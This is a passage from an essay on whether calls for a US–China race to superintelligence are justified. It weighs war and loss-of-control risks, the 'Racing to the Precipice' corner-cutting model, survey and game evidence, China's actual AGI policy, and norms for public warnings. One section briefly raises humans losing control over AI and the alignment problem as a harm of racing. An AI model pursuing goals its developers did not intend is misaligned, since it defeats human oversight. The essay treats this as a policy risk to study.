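If people's talk did bring about a race, they would share responsibility for the consequences. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the most detailed list of these in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a race to superintelligence would put both countries at risk of being overtaken, of war and of losing human control over AI.

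Race advocates themselves warn that China could overtake the United States. A race could end that way, since at most one country can win. This would be a harm of the advocacy only if China would otherwise have gone more slowly. In that case, the Americans who called for a race would have helped create the competitor they feared.

One argument is that a race would make war more likely. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. It might tempt a government to hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might believe it would win. And a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced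 chips, more likely to end in war. But they add that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that even AGI could not deliver a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear state, because the defender has too many cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a leader who believes a rival is close to such a capability could still attack to prevent it. Claims that superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, such as Aschenbrenner's, may therefore make war more likely even if Fearon is right.

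Sarah Kreps disagrees with much of this in the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, some advocacy for a race would be beneficial. But her argument depends on transparency, and a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which was secret, seems poorly suited to providing it.

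Loss of control is the gravest of the three harms and the hardest to estimate. A race would leave less time to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It would also divert money and staff from safety research, encourage secrecy and make joint research with China harder. Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is. They cite the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, two of whom have been race advocates, as fearing that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

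### Why rivals cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

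When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the team behind would prefer to cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

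An advocate who argues that the race would have happened anyway could still have made it more dangerous by persuading each side that the other's victory would be unbearable. In the model, greater enmity makes disaster more likely even though the race is already under way and nobody new joins it.

The model also supports part of the advocates' case. In it, a bigger lead allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped when he asked for a margin that the United States could use for caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's skill. That counts against Kreps's hope for transparency, though she was worried about war and they were modelling accidents. The model cannot show that talk starts races because, as Abraham and colleagues point out, it does not explain why the teams invest in AI to begin with.

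### Evidence from China and from games

Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is not racing now, it "may feel compelled to do so if the AI race narrative takes hold". They present this as a possibility and report no test of it. They also say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States has not consistently acted like a racer either, because it has loosened its chip export controls. If they are right, talk of a race to superintelligence had not brought one about by the autumn of 2026, two years after the USCC's recommendation. The advocates could then be charged with raising the risk of such a race, but not with causing one.

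The direct evidence of Chinese reactions is anecdotal. Samm Sacks relayed the Shanghai participant's complaint about the Action Plan, but that complaint concerned arguments over guardrails, not a decision in Beijing to go faster.

Race talk affects arguments about cooperation and regulation in the United States too. Transformer reports that conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how people in both countries use the race to argue against regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. These cases show people using the race as an argument, but they don't show how often it changed anyone's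 decision.

Simulation games let researchers watch people make such decisions, though without real stakes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and try to develop transformative AI. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what they had learned from almost 200 hours of play.

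The facilitators recalled that the companies usually ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Players tended to form national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players struggled to reach agreements to slow down, and deception was common even after they had. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. The facilitators came away more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

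This is some evidence about what happens in a race, and it fits the warnings of Rendall and colleagues. It is little evidence about whether talk causes one, because the rules give every player a reason to race from the start. The findings are also the recollections of three people who ran a game partly intended to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a comparable series run by RAND, in which participants face an AI crisis and advise a simulated National Security Advisor. The series is designed to prepare the American government for such a crisis, not to measure the effect of rhetoric. A test of that effect would be easy enough to design. Half the groups could read a text like the USCC's recommendation before playing, while the other half read a neutral account of the same facts.

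### Survey experiments

The nearest thing to such a test is old. It appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, carried out in June 2018. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a control group or to one of three short news articles:

- a nationalist article, quoting a National Security Council official, which argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China
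- an article quoting Elon Musk, which warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war
- an article with the same warning, quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One supported investing more in military AI, even at the risk of worsening an arms race, and the other supported cooperating with China, even if that meant losing some American advantages.

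The nationalist article had little effect on either answer. Only the Musk article made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. This is slightly hard to explain, because the Hawking article carried the same warning and had little effect. Americans on average weakly agreed with both statements, and many saw no conflict between them.

The message closest to the race advocates' own persuaded hardly anybody, but this is only limited evidence that their talk has little effect. Every participant, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning", so GovAI could measure only what the articles added to that claim, not the effect of the race framing itself. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and a short article is a much weaker stimulus than years of speeches and reports.

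A more recent experiment tested something closer to the enmity that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe. In the abstract for a seminar at the University of Hong Kong, Cheng (2026) reports a pre-registered survey experiment, for which the researcher fixed the design and predictions in advance. Messages presenting technology as a national threat significantly lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Disliking a foreign system is not the same as wanting one's own government to race, and the abstract does not give the size of the effect.

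Ordinary polls can't separate the effect of race talk from the opinions people already held. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI. President Trump's speeches may have produced some of that gap, or Republicans may have felt this way before he made them. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's framing of a race. Yet Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters, when forced to choose in April 2026, preferred stricter rules on AI even if China might take the lead. Support for US leadership in AI evidently depends a good deal on whether the question mentions a trade-off.

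These surveys and experiments all questioned members of the public. The outcome of the assurance game depends on the beliefs of the few officials in Washington and Beijing who could start or stop a national programme, and no published experiment seems to have tested how race framing affects these officials.

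## What China has said and done about AGI

In the worked example, racing made sense for American officials only if they put the chance of China racing above one third. Whether they had grounds for a figure that high depends on what "racing" means. People use the word for at least three claims: that China competes in AI, that Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before the United States. China could compete hard in AI even if none of its companies wanted AGI, and any that did might get little help from the state. An American crash programme would be a response to a Chinese one only if the third claim were true.

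ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes OpenAI as claiming that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". That is a fair reading of the State Council's 2017 plan, which is about AI in general. But a reader with AGI in mind could mistake 2030 for a Chinese deadline for AGI, which the State Council did not set.

### A serious competitor in AI

Both sides of this debate accept that China competes in AI. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a program trained to detect whether a later Chinese directive broadened or narrowed the policy in an earlier one. Among AI directives from Xi Jinping's time in office up to 2024, it found 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions. The central government changed direction far more often than the provinces, which mainly continued or carried out existing policy. A state goal of reaching AGI first should therefore appear in national documents.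 The counts provide little evidence about AGI policy, because an expansion could concern any use of AI, such as crop monitoring.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, estimated in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China's best models were two or three months behind America's in 2026. Earlier estimates had put the gap at 12 to 14 months. Chan told Congress in spring 2026 that it was several months or more. Graylin added that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

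In a paper produced with Austria's defence ministry, the Austrian institute oiip treats frontier models, computing power and talent as key to a struggle for "global hegemony" between the US and China. If that is right, China has good reasons to want AGI. But the argument concerns the structure of the competition, and Beijing may see its interests differently.

### Companies that want AGI

Several Chinese founders say openly that they are trying to build AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek ("Our destination is AGI") and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, who called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, wanted to plan for AGI on the basis of large models and "lead the world". In early 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said AGI was his company's ultimate goal. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established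 companies that have set out to build superintelligence.

This interest has lasted. On 10 January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the speakers included Tang, Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

They don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Wu described it as AI able to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities, a lower bar than performing all or nearly all cognitive tasks. His commercial reason for wanting AGI was that it would create the world's largest industry, since wages make up half of the world's GDP. Some of his competitors were less keen. Robin Li of Baidu said today's most powerful AI was far from AGI and nobody yet knew how to get there, and Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI backed away from building foundation models, the large general models on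 which other products run.

The companies that do want AGI have had much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Tang asked the government to improve the business environment and ease the pressure on startups. Founders everywhere ask governments for help, but one at the centre of a national crash programme would probably not need to make this request.

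The founders' statements show that China has people who would willingly join a state race to AGI, but not that the state has started one. Graylin argues that Chinese laboratories compete with each other far more than they coordinate against the United States, and that before January 2025 the Chinese government knew no more than the American government about what DeepSeek had achieved. He concedes that the state can direct companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake, and it has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

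### Beijing's record up to November 2024

The 2017 plan is the oldest evidence for a state race and probably the weakest. In the years that followed, Beijing concentrated on facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. ChinaTalk puts spending on the state's much-advertised AI "megaproject" at $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects. Xi said in 2018 that AI would profoundly affect the economy, society and international politics, but that doesn't show that he believed in AGI.

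China's top leaders first used a term for AGI in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, a body of the Communist Party's senior leaders, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 and for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In the same passage, it called for attention to preventing risks. 通用人工智能 is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

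The Chinese government usually explains such announcements afterwards in the official press. A couple of months after the meeting, an article in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, referred to it and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. The article described general-purpose AI as systems that could do several kinds of task, not systems that could outthink people, and said it was in its "early stages". That makes the modest reading more likely. Still, "AGI" was not a mistranslation, and an American official who saw only the translation had some reason to be alarmed.

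The officials responsible for acting on the announcement also seem to have interpreted it modestly. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included "AGI" in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Its projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives, some of which went beyond language models to include brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. But in the details, these local governments emphasised health care, public services, city management and self-driving cars.

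Regulators were in no hurry to approve chatbots either. Baidu had a demonstration version of its chatbot in March 2023, but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the public. The delay is limited evidence that China was not racing, because a government could hold back chatbots to control what they say while still pushing research as fast as possible.

Some evidence did suggest that China was pursuing AGI. In July 2023 William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published "China's Cognitive AI Research", a review of Chinese scientific literature. They concluded that the literature supported China's public claim to be working towards AGI. An American who wrote in 2024 that China was pursuing AGI could have cited this report. But Hannas and his colleagues had found a research effort, and in response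 they called for a serious programme to monitor Chinese science through open sources.

Chinese experts' views were also available in English. In May 2024, a month before *Situational Awareness*, ChinaTalk published *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a translation of a panel discussion in Beijing that spring. The panellists discussed how far away true AGI was and what the government should do for the industry. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor who follows Chinese AI policy, remarked that English-speaking audiences seldom paid attention to such discussions.

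By November 2024, the public record showed that the Chinese government took general-purpose AI seriously and funded research on it, but not that it was in a hurry to reach AGI first. Aschenbrenner's phrase "if and when the CCP mobilizes" fits this record.

### From DeepSeek to the Five-Year Plan

The case that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI became stronger in early 2025. DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and within weeks its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. In February Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was in transition "from weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In March the AI company Zhipu took investments from several state-led funds.

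The Bank of China and Alibaba promised much larger sums. In January the bank announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry, through loans, bonds, insurance and equity. Soon afterwards Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure. The table compares ChinaTalk's dollar figures for these commitments with what three American companies spent in 2024.

| Spender | Total | Per year |
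|---|---|---|
| Bank of China, for the AI industry | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion |
| Alibaba, for cloud and AI hardware | $52.4 billion over three years | $17.5 billion |
| Google, 2024 | | $52.6 billion |
| Microsoft, 2024 | | $75.6 billion |
| Amazon, 2024 | | $77.8 billion |

The comparison is rough because the Chinese sums are promises, while the American ones cover all capital spending, including on Amazon's warehouses. The Bank of China's money was also for robotics, new materials, biomanufacturing and low-altitude aircraft, and state banks tend to avoid speculative research. But the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight official AI "hubs" as a priority, and much of that spending would be useful for AGI. The gap does not seem to have closed since. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan cited estimates that American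 spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027.

The Chinese government's stated priorities for AI centre on applications. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards use. In August the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, which aims for over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. According to Transformer, it makes no reference to AGI or superintelligence. It is modelled on the 2015 Internet+ initiative, which aimed to bring the internet into every industry, and its most urgent purposes are to support the economy and cope with an ageing population. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* similarly says large-scale adoption distinguishes the Chinese approach from the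 European and American ones.

In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government pledges to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Five-year plans guide ministries and provinces, so the phrase probably means more money for research. But "explore" is a cautious verb, and the plural "paths" suggests that the government has not decided which method will work. If it expected AGI within the plan's five years, it would presumably have chosen a method or at least set a target.

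Chinese officials have also spoken about the dangers. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the party's science and technology commission, said in early 2025 that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", though this may have been diplomacy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and described the February 2025 launch of a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A government can worry about AGI and still race towards it, as some American advocates do. The worry is also mild evidence that some people in Beijing believe AGI is possible.

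Beijing's chip policy is harder to reconcile with a race. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying them. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that, judging by remarks from the American commerce secretary, Nvidia had sold none in China. A state that expected AGI in two or three years would want every good chip it could get. Beijing apparently preferred to protect its own chipmakers, which makes more sense if it is preparing for decades of competition.

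### The case against a state race

The best-known argument against the race narrative is "The Most Dangerous Fiction" by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and Cave's co-author in 2018. He circulated it in 2025 and published it as a book chapter in 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the narrative of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

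The claim that China is racing to AGI could be true even if only Americans make it, since foreigners might be the only people describing a secret Chinese programme. Testing the claim therefore requires separate evidence about what China is doing. Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for this evidence in Beijing's long-term development goals. In his essay for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he wrote that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI."

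Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI might at some point let the leading country hold "a lasting global advantage", although his title might suggest that he thinks a decisive strategic advantage is a fantasy. He calls it a fiction that China is already racing for that advantage.

Other China specialists hold much the same view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are convinced that AI is important but not that AGI is close. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how governments imagine AI, also describes Chinese policy as treating AI as a tool for modernisation and social stability.

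These opinions are not fully independent. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and it quotes Chan and Sheehan. Most of these people rely on the same few Chinese documents. Their agreement is still evidence, because they know the country and read the documents in the original, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

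In April 2025, ChinaTalk argued both cases in an invented dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central project and no "whole nation" effort of the kind that had produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. The Believer's best point, in its view, was that DeepSeek's success might be changing all this. ChinaTalk also warned that its verdict applied only to the situation at the time, and would change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while talking differently in public.

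The Five-Year Plan is the clearest change in official language since then, but the change is small. Companies have changed more. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

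### The case for one

R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, joined Chan for the Brookings discussion and partly disagreed with him. He agreed that "race" was too simple a description, and that American laboratories were "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government and its laboratories were chasing applications. But he thought American politicians often used the race to justify policies they wanted anyway, whereas in China competition was "more baked into the dynamic". If he is right about China, its leaders might turn to AGI quickly once they thought it would decide the contest.

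In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could gain that influence by selling cheap models and robots to the rest of the world, so the assessment doesn't settle whether the state is racing to AGI.

"Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models", published by Hannas and colleagues at CSET in January 2025, describes leading Chinese scientists who doubted that language models alone would lead to general intelligence. They wanted to pursue other methods, some of which had state support. Transformer gives the example of Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Zhu thinks true AGI has to be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. So does Andrew Yao, the only Chinese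 winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

These other methods weaken the most common argument that China is not in a state race to AGI, which is that Beijing has not gathered its computing power in one place. Transformer calls centralised computing "a necessary condition" for a serious state programme to build AGI as Silicon Valley defines it. The Believer in ChinaTalk's dialogue blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small data centres, many of them partly idle. The Skeptic's answer is a good one if AGI requires enormous clusters. But if Zhu and Yao are right, a state could pursue AGI seriously through robotics and brain science, and the scattered chips would be much weaker evidence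 that China is not racing.

The Chinese government is funding several unproven methods, which also weakens the idea of a race because these are long-term bets. Nothing in the CSET reports suggests a deadline or a plan to finish before the Americans. The reports do show that the Chinese state is interested in AGI. On the public evidence, it has been interested since at least 2023 and has treated AGI as one research goal among many.

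### Military AI, travel limits and the chance of a secret programme

Advocates of an American race sometimes point to China's armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as on the horizon. In "Harnessed Lightning" (2021), three other CSET researchers examined 343 of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the systems they found were for jobs like analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair and steering drones. These systems could make a war over Taiwan more dangerous, but an army can buy all of them without trying to build AGI.

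China's limits on travel by AI experts look more like preparation for a race, but the reported reasons for them would also make sense for a country protecting an ordinary strategic industry. In March 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports. According to the *Journal*, officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as had happened to a Huawei executive in Canada.

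China could still have an AGI programme that outsiders can't see. There is a precedent, since it developed its atomic bomb in secret. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". They add that neither China nor the US has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing *The New Yorker*, reports that one official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". This unsupported allegation is a reason to ask for evidence when others claim that China has a secret programme, though it doesn't make their claims false.

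A large programme would be hard to hide completely. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about how the United States might run its own, suggests monitoring how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how many chips are smuggled in and what the most important researchers are doing. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI before. Monitoring electricity may work less well in China than elsewhere because, as Edelman noted, its grid has more spare capacity. A smaller project using some of Zhu's preferred methods would be even harder to detect.

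The easiest way to detect a secret Chinese AGI project may be to watch whether researchers stop publishing and speaking in public. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that they were building a bomb. Chinese AI laboratories still publish detailed papers with most of their major models and let anyone download many of the models. In January 2026 several of their best-known researchers discussed AGI publicly in Beijing.

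## How much evidence a public claim about a rival needs

When the USCC published its report in November 2024, Jacob Helberg, one of its commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong 2024). The public record at the time did not show that it was. That does not settle whether Helberg did anything wrong, because a warning can be reasonable long before anyone has proof.

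### Belief and assertion

W. K. Clifford gave the strictest answer in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsafe, but he talks himself out of his doubts and lets it sail full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. His other example is closer to race advocacy. Agitators on an island publicly accuse a religious group of using unfair means to teach its doctrines to children. A commission finds the group innocent, and the agitators could easily have found this out themselves. Clifford thought they were still to blame, even though they sincerely believed their accusations.

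William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that we want to find the truth as well as avoid error, and that people who wait for conclusive evidence will miss some truths. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound. This matters for threats because a country that waits for proof of a rival's programme may get it too late.

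Saying something in public goes further than believing it. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argued that people should assert only what they know. Suppose a large lottery has been drawn but nobody has announced the result. The odds against your ticket are enormous, yet a friend who tells you flatly that it didn't win has overstepped, because he doesn't know that. Jennifer Lackey thought this rule too strict. In "Norms of Assertion" (2007), she described a creationist teacher who recognises that the evidence supports evolution and so tells her pupils that humans evolved. The teacher doesn't believe what she says, so she can't know it, but she has done nothing wrong. Lackey's rule is that people should assert only what it is reasonable for them to believe, and should assert it at least partly because it is reasonable to believe.

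Helberg could have met Lackey's rule by saying that China was working towards AGI, since CSET's 2023 review of Chinese research supported that. "Racing" adds haste and a wish to get there first. Unless he had unpublished evidence for this, his statement fails both Lackey's rule and Williamson's. He could have met both by saying that China may be racing towards AGI.

### The cost of being wrong

How sure a person needs to be also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Rudner made this argument in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953). No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. They rightly demand more before calling a drug free of poison than before calling a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had made themselves that the first bomb would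 not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) to the choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting more of the borderline slides as cancer will raise more false alarms but miss fewer real cases. Analysts make a similar choice when they translate 通用人工智能. One who always translates it as "artificial general intelligence" will find more Chinese AGI programmes than one who prefers "general-purpose AI".

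Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let others weigh the consequences. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it. Still, Jeffrey's advice suits a body like the USCC, which exists to inform the people who will decide. American intelligence analysts work roughly this way, under a directive that gives each expression of likelihood a numerical range, such as 20 to 45 per cent for "unlikely".

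### A threshold for warning

Suppose an adviser has to decide whether to warn Congress that China is racing to AGI. Missing a real race would do 10 units of harm, and a false alarm would do 4. If *p* is the probability that China is racing, the expected harm is 10*p* from silence and 4(1 − *p*) from a warning. These are equal when *p* is 4/14, or about 29 per cent, and above that the adviser should warn Congress.

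An adviser can therefore be right to warn of a race that probably isn't happening. Intelligence agencies would call a threat with a 30 per cent probability "unlikely", yet it would still justify a warning. This is the best defence of people who raise alarms on incomplete evidence, but it only applies if they are honest about the odds. Nobody is entitled to say that China *is* racing when the probability is 30 per cent.

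The threshold also depends on what the adviser proposes. Hannas and his colleagues at CSET asked only for closer monitoring of Chinese science. If monitoring would waste 0.5 when there was no race and save 5 when there was one, it would be worth proposing once the probability of a race reached about 9 per cent. A national crash programme would waste far more if there were no race, so whoever proposes one needs better evidence.

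A false alarm can also help to create the threat. The calculation so far has ignored the harm of being in a race at all, including the greater danger of war and accidents, which even a well-prepared country would face. This harm affects the adviser's choice only if the warning might start the race, because if China is already racing, the United States faces it either way. Suppose the harm of being in a race is 10, and a false alarm has a 30 per cent chance of provoking China into one. The expected harm of a false alarm then rises from 4 to 7, and the threshold for warning rises from 29 per cent to 7/17, or 41 per cent. If the chance of provoking China is 60 per cent, the threshold is 50 per cent.

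An advocate who thinks Beijing watches Washington closely and reacts should want more evidence before calling for a race, though nobody knows exactly how much more.

### What the Commission had to go on

As soon as the USCC's report came out, Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence to support Helberg's statement. Lovely found none, and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in recommendations to race for it.

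The technology chapter supports his claim. More than 25 of its pages are about AI, and none mentions AGI. The USCC set out China's aims in a single paragraph. It wrote that Chinese commentators saw the defeat of China's best Go player by a Google program in May 2017 as a "Sputnik moment", and that the State Council published its AI plan two months later. ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry in late 2022, and in 2024 the premier announced an initiative to spread digital technology through traditional industries. This is evidence that China wanted to lead in AI, but not that it wanted to build AGI.

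Some of what the commissioners reported is evidence against a close race. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind American ones. Robin Li of Baidu complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Neither man was neutral, but their remarks don't suggest that China was about to reach AGI.

The commissioners were careful about evidence elsewhere in the same chapter. They described Chinese claims of breakthroughs in code-breaking and radar as "difficult to confirm". When they cited 119 Chinese military contracts for AI, they warned that the figures were a dated snapshot of unclassified purchases. They gave no such warning about the AGI recommendation, although they had less evidence for it and were asking for much more.

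Helberg's remark was not part of the report. Reuters printed it with an ellipsis after "AGI", so he may have given reasons that Reuters cut. Lovely asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. Lovely also pointed out that far more people would read a 300-word news story than a report of nearly 800 pages, and the story included no challenge to the claim.

Lovely also found technical mistakes, which do appear in the chapter. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. They called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model", and wrote the garbled claim that generative models "transmit algorithms into text, images, audio, video, and code". In places they compared ChatGPT, an application, with the models that underlie such applications. Lovely's last complaint was about the muddled definition of AGI. In March 2026, in a paper for the Commission's research group, Luong still credited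 the definition of AGI to the 2024 report.

Lovely's audit also contains two minor errors, neither of which affects his main finding. He wrote that the whole report has 344 endnotes, but the technology chapter alone has 626. He wrote that "ChatGPT-3" appears several times, but it appears once in the chapter's discussion of AI.

### Objections to the audit

Some readers objected that Lovely's own evidence about China was thin. He had relied heavily on the 2017 plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth about $190 billion in today's money by 2030. He argued that this looked like ordinary industrial policy, because the target was not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for China and was below the forecast of $224 billion for the United States. But almost everyone's view of AI had changed since 2017, and a government that secretly decided to race after ChatGPT's release would not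 have revised an old plan to say so.

Lovely answered that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a race was itself fairly convincing evidence that there was none. How convincing it is depends on how hard the Commission looked. Suppose we initially think a race is 30 per cent likely. If a careful search would uncover a real race six times out of ten, finding nothing should reduce our estimate to about 15 per cent. If a careless search would uncover one only one time in ten, finding nothing should reduce it only to about 28 per cent. Lovely thought the report was careless, and the more careless it was, the weaker its failure to find a race is as evidence that China wasn't racing.

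Readers complained that Lovely was nitpicking, since a person can confuse ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and still understand that AGI would matter enormously. That is true, and the mistakes aren't evidence about Beijing's intentions, but they do suggest that the Commission didn't check its work carefully. Lovely replied that the Commission should have found one knowledgeable person to read a draft before making this its top recommendation, which seems right.

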